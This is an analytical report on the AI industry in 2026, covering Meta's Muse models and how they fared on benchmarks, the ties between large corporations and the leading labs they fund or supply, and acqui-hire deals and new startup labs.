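On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which it had trained at Prometheus. Wang told Axios that these were "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world". Fried (2026) added in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that it was not yet clear whether Meta's advantages would hold up in independent tests.

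Meta published a table of 14 results for five models. *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, counts seven in which one of the two Wonder models came first and six in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did. Meta did best on long programming projects and on memory, though the memory test was its own. On one of the programming tests, SWE-Marathon, Meta reported 57.5%, but Wonder Full scored 53.1% in the test's official ranking, less than two points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of Meta's winning scores belonged to Wonder Full, which only subscribers to its coding product could use. The ordinary Muse Wonder, which any developer could pay to build on, beat all three rival models on just four of the 14 tests.

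The independent index initially supported Meta's account. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Wonder Full scored 56 points, two behind Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI research, also placed the Wonder models behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. But he asked whether Meta belonged in the first tier with OpenAI and Anthropic or in a second with Google and xAI.

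On 27 October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index. For the first time, most of the score came from tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and a quarter came from scientific research tasks. Opus 5.5 now scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50. Wonder Full still came first on one of the nine tests, on reading professional documents, but Muse Wonder scored only 44 overall. Muse Spark 1.3, which had ranked third in the world eight weeks earlier, now scored 37, one point more than Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model.

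November's releases widened the gap between Meta and the leaders. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model at 65 points. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, five points above its predecessor, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Muse Wonder was then 21 points behind the leader and 16 behind Google.

These scores give a rough estimate of Meta's gap in months, measured by how long before each Meta release another developer had reached the same level. Muse Spark scored one point less than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Muse Spark 1.1 tied with GPT-5.4, then four months old. Muse Spark 1.3 beat the models that had led in July, and Wonder Full beat those that had led at the start of September. The estimate for Muse Wonder on the new index has to rest on how fast the leaders were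 improving. OpenAI had gained about four points a month since early October. If that was also the pace before then, Muse Wonder was about three and a half months behind at its release and about five behind by late November.

| Meta's model | Index score | Best score then | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | 52 | 57 | At least 2 months |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | 51 | 60 | About 4 months |
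| Muse Spark 1.3, September 2026 | 62 | Third place | Under 2 months |
| Muse Wonder Full, October 2026, old index | 56 | 58 | Under 6 weeks |
| Muse Wonder, October 2026, new index | 44 | 58 | About 3½ months |
| Muse Wonder, late November 2026, new index | 44 | 65 | About 5 months |

Artificial Analysis changed the index several times during these months, so the scores in different rows cannot be compared directly. Wonder Full also did better than Muse Wonder, and on the new index its gap at release was probably shorter than three and a half months.

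Critics usually accuse a developer of "benchmaxxing", or training for the benchmarks, when its models do well on familiar tests and badly on new ones. Meta answered this accusation in advance. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares results on tasks like those Meta had trained for with results on tasks it had not targeted. Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than Meta would have predicted from Muse Spark 1.3. The test is sensible, but it compares Meta's models only with each other. Wonder Full may well handle new problems better than Muse Spark did and still handle them worse than Opus 5.5.

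The drop may have a more innocent explanation than training for the benchmark. The new index gives more weight to science and hard programming, and Meta built Wonder mainly for personal and office work. Chinese open-weight models fell back at the same time, so the cause was not unique to Meta. But it hardly matters which explanation is right for judging progress towards AGI, because a model that falls well behind on research tasks is some way from the frontier in either case.

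### Whether Meta can stay close

In about eighteen months, Meta went from a failed model to between a few weeks and four months behind the leaders. The company puts the time at fourteen months, measured from the start of its overhaul. Such fast progress is evidence against the view that newcomers can no longer get near the frontier. Meta has not shown that it can lead, or stay close for more than one round of releases.

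Forecasts of how Meta would compare with Google have been poor. In July, Kan and colleagues thought it very possible that Meta would be ahead of Google within six months. By late November, Google had pulled well ahead of Meta on the index, and SemiAnalysis admitted that it had been wrong to predict the decline of Google's models. The two leading developers are far ahead of the rest on SemiAnalysis's own benchmark, which has 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. The best model from any other developer, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%.

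Muse Wonder is also expensive, at $6.95 for an average task on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points more and costs $1.27. Meta does much better with small models, where its Muse Ember equals Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. Meta has good reason to make cheap models well, since it has billions of users to serve for free, but models of that kind are far from the frontier.

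It is also unclear how many people choose Meta's models when they have an alternative. More than 3.6 billion people use its apps every day, and in September it launched a personal agent, also called Muse, that people can message inside WhatsApp. But people open WhatsApp to talk to their friends, so the app's size isn't evidence of how useful they find the agent. Developers' choices are better evidence because developers can switch easily, and SemiAnalysis's decision not to use Muse Spark 1.1 counts slightly against Meta. If outside developers and businesses don't pay for the Muse models, Meta will have to keep funding them from advertising revenue.

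Zuckerberg has so far been willing to let Meta spend more cash than it takes in. Kan and colleagues name three things that would make them doubt his resolve: a long-term contract to sell compute that Meta could not take back, the closure of the unit that writes training tasks, or the loss of its top researchers. They think any one of these might be enough to end the attempt.

### Whether a company with less money could do it

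Between Llama 4 and Muse Wonder, Meta changed its leaders, researchers, data, testing and training methods, and greatly increased its compute. Nobody outside the company can say how much each change contributed. The Behemoth post-mortem suggests that Meta most lacked people and organisation in 2025, and those were the cheaper part of its spending. On that reading, Microsoft or Amazon could repeat what Meta did if they wanted to, though they would start from a somewhat different position. Meta had built leading open-weight models before Llama 4, so it was recovering an ability it had recently lost, and the researchers it hired brought up-to-date knowledge of how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their models.

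A startup could not have bought Prometheus and would have struggled to match Meta's pay. But Meta's results do not prove that a developer needs that much money to get as far as Meta has. On the rebuilt index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, scored 46, two points more than Meta's Muse Wonder. Moonshot has far less compute than Meta.

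## Whether corporations that fund and supply the leading labs are also their rivals

Microsoft, Amazon and Google own parts of the labs they compete with, and SpaceX earns billions of dollars renting computers to one of these labs. Meta has no leading lab as a partner, so any business it wins from OpenAI or Anthropic is a clear gain. Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 IPO described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) quotes this passage and sets out the terms.

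### How each tie changes the incentive to compete

Suppose a corporation owns a quarter of a lab and launches a model that takes customers from it. The corporation's profit rises by $100 million a year, and the lab's falls by the same amount. The corporation bears a quarter of the lab's loss through its shares, so it is only $75 million better off, which is still a good reason to compete. But the lab may lose more than the corporation gains, for example because the new model is so cheap that the lab has to cut its own prices. If the lab lost $400 million, the corporation's share of the loss would be $100 million, which would cancel out its gain.

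In general, a corporation that owns a share s of a lab profits from competing with it when the corporation's gain, g, is larger than its share of the lab's loss, s × l. Competing is therefore profitable as long as the lab loses less than 1/s dollars for every dollar the corporation gains. The table applies this rule to the stakes in Anthropic that Lichtenberg reports and to Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) puts at 27%.

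| Owner and lab | Stake | Lab's loss per dollar gained at which competing stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 27% | $3.70 |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% | $6.85 |
| Amazon in Anthropic, if it converts all its loans into shares | 23.6% | $4.24 |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | $7.46 |

These limits are high, so a stake in a lab should rarely be enough on its own to stop a corporation from competing. Stakes matter most when the corporation sells very cheaply. They also work as insurance against losing to the lab. For example, Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so if OpenAI builds AGI first, Microsoft would lose less by coming second than Meta would.

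The stakes give the labs no similar reason to compete less hard with their investors, because the labs don't own comparable stakes in them. The investors can't order the labs to hold back, either. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and a company that the founders control has 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has a slightly smaller stake than Microsoft does, but it appoints the board.

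How much a supply contract discourages the supplier from competing with a lab depends on how the lab pays. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. Google and Amazon will get that money even if they take some of Anthropic's customers, so these contracts hardly discourage them from competing unless the competition would leave Anthropic unable to pay. Fees that rise with the lab's sales discourage competition more. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought its Claude models through a cloud provider, which keeps part of the price.

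A supplier can also harm a lab without building a better model. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud providers may put their own need for chips first. They can also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms on their platforms and may use what they learn in their own products.

A corporation that buys models from a lab has a reason to build its own, since it would avoid paying the lab's profit margin and could bargain for a lower price. But it only needs a model good enough for the work it now pays the lab to do. Much of that work is routine, and a cheap model can often handle it. Microsoft's and Amazon's recent models fit this motive well.

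### Microsoft

Microsoft became free to pursue AGI on its own in October 2025, when it signed a new contract with OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right to be asked first when OpenAI needed computing power.

The contract also gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology that few companies get from a competitor. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including the models' weights, design and fine-tuning code. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030 or when an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before then, the contract limits the computing power it can use. Microsoft said these limits were significantly larger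 than the systems used to train the leading models at the time, so they were unlikely to constrain it at first.

In April 2026 the two companies loosened the arrangement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. If OpenAI reaches that total either way, a customer who switches from OpenAI to a Microsoft model delays the payments but doesn't reduce the amount Microsoft receives.

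Microsoft released its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, in June 2026. In July it began using its own models for some app features where they were cheaper or where customers needed their data to stay in a particular place. OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of the traffic in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*).

MAI-Base-2, the base model that Suleyman praised to employees in October, is a better sign of what Microsoft might do at the frontier. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token. Microsoft trained it in 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Suleyman claimed that it needed a twelfth of the computation of a DeepSeek model, but 凤凰网 points out that he did not specify which one.

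In November he published a figure that outsiders could compare with OpenAI's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that labs report their models' log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower score is better. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports that Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, compared with about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models.

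The differences look small because the scale is logarithmic. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, as is usual, Microsoft's model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 44%, compared with about 40% for GPT-4 and 37% for GPT-3.5. In October Suleyman had said that his model beat the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol. His public claim in November was only that it was "in the same ballpark", though the two comparisons may have used different tests. By then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.

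Even an excellent base model is some way from a frontier product, because it has only learned to continue text. If a user asks it to fix a bug, it may well write something like a forum discussion of the bug. Only post-training teaches it to follow the instruction, open the right files, run the tests and keep working for hours without losing track, and perplexity doesn't measure any of these abilities.

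On 17 November Microsoft released seven models and advertised them mainly on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2 achieves 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price, and 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. One of the other models looks for security flaws, and another makes images. The company's website still offered MAI-Thinking-1, the model from June, for complex reasoning.

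Microsoft has the compute to be a serious competitor and the contractual right to become one. It can evidently pretrain a large model well, but by the end of November it had not released a general model near the frontier. It also still has more to gain financially from OpenAI's success than from competing with it. 东方财富网's *OpenAI或贡献微软过半AI收入* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI supplies more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue, and perhaps nearly 70%. The estimate depends on assumptions about what counts as AI revenue, but even if the share is only half, Microsoft would put much of that revenue at risk by weakening OpenAI.

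### Amazon

Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and its shares in the company were worth about $161 billion at the public offering price of $83 each. It provided part of the money in 2023 and 2024 as loans that it can convert into shares at $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, according to the website index.vn. Amazon can now profit whichever of the two labs does better, so beating either of them is less urgent.

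Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI models and chips, acknowledged that the company had meanwhile gone a year without releasing one of its own Nova models and that customers were asking awkward questions, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, the first model from a team it had formed 11 months earlier. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time, and unlike the Nova models it has open weights, according to Faisal's *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (2026).

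The table below gives some of the results from Amazon (2026). Amazon's main coding test uses tasks from its own businesses that it kept out of Ergo's training. The other results come from a second private test, with much longer tasks, and from two public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the Chinese open-weight model that slightly outscored Muse Wonder in October, and GPT-5.5 belongs to OpenAI's previous generation.

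| Test (% of tasks solved) | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's coding test (private) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Very long tasks (private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 44.9 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE, coding (public) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 6.3 | 67.9 | 61.2 |

Ergo beats Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but it scores 20 points lower on Amazon's private coding test and solves about a third as many very long tasks. A score close to the leaders' on one public coding test is therefore weak evidence that a model is close to the frontier, and Microsoft's claim to reach 96% of Opus 5.5's performance deserves the same caution.

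Amazon's private tests may also overstate Ergo's ability. Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three, but on only one of the nine public tests in the full table. Kimi's developers may have trained for the public tests, or Ergo may be better suited to Amazon's kind of work. In either case, Ergo is clearly better than GPT-5.5 and clearly worse than the models Anthropic and OpenAI were selling in the autumn, so Amazon is months rather than years behind in coding. It is much further behind in science.

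Ergo's main attraction is its price. It costs $1.41 for an average task on the private coding test, about a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5. Ergo also fails more often, so a fairer comparison is the cost per solved task, which is about $2.16 for Ergo and almost eight times as much, about $16.50, for Opus 5.5. The Rundown AI adds that retries and human checking would reduce the savings.

At this price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic could make it unprofitable for Amazon to take Anthropic's customers. Suppose a customer who now spends $100 on Opus 5.5 could do the same work with Ergo for $10. If both companies earn the same profit on each dollar of sales, Anthropic loses ten times as much as Amazon gains. With a 14.6% stake, Amazon is worse off whenever Anthropic's loss is more than 6.85 times Amazon's gain, so here it would end up slightly behind, even before counting the fee it might have earned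 on Claude. But Amazon loses nothing on its stake if the customer would otherwise have chosen a Chinese model or no model. It is advertising Ergo to businesses that want an American alternative to Chinese models, which it can win without hurting Anthropic.

The licence suggests that Amazon cares at least as much about its cloud as about Ergo. Anyone can download and run Ergo, but a company with more than $20 million of revenue in any 12 months needs Amazon's agreement to sell access to it. Amazon is also willing to sell its partners' models. At the launch, DeSantis promised to adapt a new chip to other models, "whether those built by Amazon or by our partners" (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

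For now, Amazon is best described as a follower with an unusually large budget. Its new team reached this level in 11 months and could get closer to the leaders, and the published terms of Amazon's investments don't forbid that. It is less certain that Amazon wants to spend what that would take, since it already owns shares in two companies that are ahead.

### Google

Google is the clearest example of a corporation that owns part of a lab and still competes seriously with it. In November 2026, Google's best model was two points behind OpenAI's and five behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index. That month Google bought another $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, bringing its total investment to about $33 billion. At the offering price, its stake was worth about $147 billion.

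Google also has to divide its chips between its own Gemini models and Anthropic, to which it has promised many of them. Microsoft and Amazon have faced this choice less sharply so far. The minimum payments in Anthropic's contract average about $1.4 billion a month. Google is itself short of capacity, and from October 2026 it pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). If Google were determined to stop Anthropic, it would presumably have kept more of its chips for Gemini. It seems content to earn money from Anthropic's growth while it tries to build better models.

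This has helped Anthropic become one of the two strongest developers, but it is somewhat exposed to its rivals. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX. Together with its minimum payments to Google and Amazon, that comes to about $350 billion, all for companies that sell competing models. Having three suppliers gives Anthropic some protection, because it could turn to the others if one cut it off. But it would struggle in a general chip shortage, when its rivals would have the most reason to keep chips for themselves.

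Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into such partnerships, told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Her concern is reasonable, but so far the conflict of interest has not stopped Google or Anthropic from building leading models, and they should count as two competitors.

### SpaceX

Musk merged xAI into SpaceX and has agreed to buy the coding company Cursor. SpaceX's Grok models have at times come close to the best. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reports that Grok 4.6 scored about the same on the Artificial Analysis index as GPT-5.6 Sol, when Sol was still OpenAI's leading model, and slightly below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Musk predicted that the next version would "exceed all current models". John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios that he would not say SpaceX and Meta had caught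 up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

SpaceX may not have made all of this progress on its own. According to a story in The Information, which 董 summarises in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单，“算力租赁”ARR高达260亿美元*, xAI spent months training its coding model on Claude's answers. Anthropic cut off xAI's access in January 2026, but some engineers kept using Claude through personal accounts. Two people told The Information that xAI had also reached Anthropic's models through another company, most recently in mid-May. Musk testified in court in May that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and said the practice was common in the industry.

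By mid-May Anthropic was also SpaceX's customer. On 6 May it had announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces how the deal grew. In June SpaceX told investors that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or roughly $45 billion in total. By October the two companies had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion. The monthly payment would rise to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December.

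These totals assume that the contracts run for their full terms, into 2029. Either company can end them on 90 days' notice after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027. Musk wrote that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the contracts ended, it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. Google's contract, worth about $30 billion if it runs to June 2029, has a similar termination clause that applies from the start of 2027. Musk said in late November that Google would like even more capacity (Kowalski 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

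The short notice periods leave SpaceX free to resume competing on a larger scale. They are also awkward for Anthropic, which rents a large part of its computers from a competitor that could ask for them back within three months.

But SpaceX would lose a lot of money by doing so. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue of $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, almost two thirds of that total. Training its own models also costs SpaceX more because it gives up rent on every chip it keeps for Grok. Google pays about $8,400 a month per chip. At that rate, the chips Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2 would have brought in about $170 million over the 38 days, though they may be a different type from the ones Google rents. SpaceX could easily give that up for one training run, but keeping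 several hundred thousand chips for years of experiments, reinforcement learning and running Grok for customers would cost it tens of billions of dollars in lost rent.

SpaceX has no known stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Musk has fought OpenAI in court. He clearly wants to beat both labs, and SpaceX makes its own decisions. It is uncertain how much of its compute SpaceX will keep for competing with them. If it lets the contracts continue after March 2027 and keeps adding customers, it will look more like a supplier to the leading labs than a challenger.

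### Nvidia and Apple

Nvidia, whose chips most developers use, committed $10 billion to a sale of Anthropic shares in which Google also took part. It also makes its own open-weight models, the Nemotron series, which are useful for some purposes but far from the frontier. In Amazon's comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 4.1% of the private coding tasks and none of the very long ones, but it did fairly well on a test of office work. Amazon ran most of these tests itself, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

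Nvidia has less reason than any of the others to try for the lead. It earns most when many competing developers need chips, and free models encourage more companies to buy the hardware to run them. Trying to beat its customers would give them another reason to switch to Google's or Amazon's chips. Nvidia is not a competitor itself, but it probably increases the number of competitors by supplying them.

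Apple could afford to build a frontier model as easily as Meta can, but it chose to license one. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's own AI models on Google's Gemini. Apple therefore fails the first test of a serious competitor, since its most important models start from another company's work. The decision makes commercial sense because Apple makes most of its money from selling devices. A customer is unlikely to give up an iPhone because its assistant is a few months behind the best, and Apple can look for another supplier when the contract ends. Apple would have a stronger reason to build its own model if Google began to reserve its best models for Android phones.

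## Whether buying and hiring startup teams removes competitors

Several startups stopped competing with the leading AI labs when large corporations hired the people who ran them. Whether this removed any serious competitors depends on how far those startups could have got if they had kept their staff.

### How a hire-and-license deal works

The best-documented deal is the one Microsoft announced with Inflection on 19 March 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it and described its terms in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It paid Inflection for a licence to its technology, and separately for a promise from Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring. It also enlarged its existing credit line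 to Inflection and agreed to have some of the engineers it hired help Inflection temporarily. The CMA removed the sums from its ruling, but MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* (2024) gives the reported total as $650 million.

Companies in the United States must notify the government before most mergers and acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million. *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Torys, explains how a hire-and-license deal can avoid this. The law covers purchases of shares and assets. Employees are free to change jobs, and because the licence is non-exclusive, the startup still owns its technology and can license it to others, so formally the deal includes no purchase that requires notification. The startup can pass the licence fee on to its investors, who might otherwise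 object to losing the team they funded.

The startup keeps its name, its existing models and some cash, but few of the people who could improve the models. The CMA noted that technology in this field soon becomes obsolete if nobody keeps developing it. Inflection appointed a new chief executive on the day of the announcement and turned to selling AI to businesses. Five months later it said it would limit how many messages people could send to its chatbot, Pi.

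### Was Inflection a serious competitor?

The CMA ruled that the deal was a merger in substance, because the team and the licence together let Microsoft carry on Inflection's work. It cleared the deal anyway in September 2024. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by UK web visits in February 2024, and its audience was barely growing. Pi stood out for its emotional intelligence, which rivals could have copied if users had come to value it. Microsoft's internal documents hardly mentioned Inflection.

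These are good reasons to think that chatbot users lost little, but weaker reasons to think that the race to AGI lost nothing. In the same table of web visits, Anthropic's Claude was also below 5% in January and February 2024, and Anthropic is now one of the two strongest developers. Anthropic was better placed than the other startup, because Claude's share was rising and Amazon and Google were backing the company. Still, nobody could have told from web traffic which of the two would become a leader.

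The CMA found that the general intelligence and accuracy of Inflection's chatbot, Pi, were broadly comparable to those of many competitors. A few documents from late 2022 to mid-2023 from one company, whose name the CMA removed, described Inflection as a potential competitor in AGI. The context suggests that the company was OpenAI. Later documents from the same company focused more on how it and Inflection differed.

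In early 2024 Inflection trained its own models and was not far behind the leaders, but it probably could not have paid for the next generation. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions to Pi were unlikely to fund new models. Microsoft had an obvious interest in saying so, but the CMA also expected Inflection to have serious trouble winning customers and carrying out its plans. It is therefore doubtful that hiring Inflection's team removed a serious competitor.

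### Adept, Character.AI and Windsurf

Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and several other founders in June 2024, and reportedly paid about $330 million for a licence. Adept was training models to operate ordinary office software. It said its original plan, which included building general intelligence, would have required a lot of effort to raise money. The remaining staff continued to work on agents. Adept had never released a general model that matched the best ones, and by its own account it was already giving up on building one.

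It is harder to say whether Google's deal with Character.AI removed a competitor. In August 2024 Google rehired the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in a deal that press reports valued at about $2.7 billion. Shazeer was one of the inventors of the transformer, so few people were better qualified to build a frontier model. Character.AI also received between 5% and 10% of UK chatbot visits in early 2024, according to the CMA, more than Claude did in January. But people mostly used it to talk to fictional characters, and the company had not shown that this could pay for frontier training. After the deal it kept the chatbot and relied on other developers' open-weight models instead of building large ones itself.

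Google's July 2025 deal with Windsurf did not remove a frontier developer, because Windsurf made a programming tool that depended heavily on other companies' models. Google hired Windsurf's two co-founders and members of its research team, according to Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three US senators who wrote to the competition agencies about such deals. Google also reportedly paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology. Cognition, which also makes AI programming tools, bought the rest of Windsurf within days, so Windsurf's product and many of its employees stayed in the market.

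### SpaceX buys Cursor

SpaceX bought Cursor, another AI programming tool, outright. In April 2026 it obtained the right either to buy the company for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). The two companies signed a merger agreement in June. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, reports that the merger took effect on 14 August and that SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares.

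Cursor was not a serious competitor when SpaceX bought it, since it had based its coding model on Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's open-weight models (The Decoder, 2026). But it might have become one. Many programmers used its product, and their work could show Cursor where its models failed. Investors would probably have given a company worth $60 billion several billion dollars for chips. Cursor said that SpaceX's chips would let it build models that were stronger and cheaper to run (Sunil, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*, 2026). The purchase therefore strengthened a corporation that already trained its own models, and ended the chance that Cursor would do the same independently.

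### What competition authorities have done

Germany's competition authority agreed with the CMA that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection. Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) values the deal at over €400 million. That met the value threshold for a review under German law, but the authority could not review the deal because Pi had too few German users. The European Commission had dropped the matter two months earlier because the deal did not meet the EU's thresholds, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not Meet EU Merger Thresholds* (2024).

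US officials began to criticise such deals publicly in 2026. In January, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was checking whether companies used them to escape merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). Another commissioner, Mark Meador, worried that a company might hire people mainly to keep them from its rivals. In March, a senior FTC official argued that the deals clearly count as purchases of assets (Koenig, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, 2026). If the courts agreed, a hire-and-license deal would no longer avoid notification. Ferguson was more cautious in June, telling MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting the deals before they closed but was still studying whether its existing powers were sufficient.

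The most concrete step is a Justice Department investigation into whether Nvidia tried to avoid antitrust review in its deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Méndez of Reuters reports the investigation, citing the New York Times. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price at $20 billion, while Méndez gives $17 billion. The department may impose a fine but probably won't require the companies to undo the deal.

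A fine would make the deal more expensive but would leave Groq's engineers at Nvidia. An authority could probably do little else once the team had moved, because it cannot send researchers back to their former employer the way it can force a corporation to sell a subsidiary. To preserve a startup as a competitor, it would have to act before the team moved.

Ferguson has also said that these workarounds "aren't necessary anymore", because the FTC now treats ordinary acquisitions more fairly, according to Consilium Law. SpaceX completed the Cursor purchase two months after signing the agreement. If large purchases go through that easily, closing the loophole would do little to preserve the number of competitors, since corporations could buy the startups instead. Law firms still advise some caution. *Can Your Deal Withstand Heightened FTC and DOJ "Killer Acquisition" Scrutiny?* (Hoppe, 2026)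 warns technology companies that US officials increasingly suspect them of buying AI startups to neutralise those startups.

### Researchers who leave to start their own labs

Microsoft told the CMA that teams also move from established companies to startups, and that some of those startups have become strong competitors. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, is the obvious example. Since 2024, many well-known researchers have tried to repeat its success with their own startups.

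| Lab | Founder and previous employer | Reported funding, at least | First model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | $1 billion | None |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, OpenAI | $2 billion | Inkling, July 2026 |
| Reflection | Former Google DeepMind researchers | $2 billion | Beam, October 2026 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta | $1.03 billion | None |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | None |

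Thinking Machines has released the most for outsiders to judge. It trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, some of them generated with Kimi K2.5, and released the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gave it 41 points, 19 fewer than the best model that month. Meta's first Muse Spark, which roughly matched the leaders' February models, had 43, so Inkling was at least five months behind when it came out. Thinking Machines said Inkling was not the strongest model available and hoped customers would choose it because they could adapt it to their own work.

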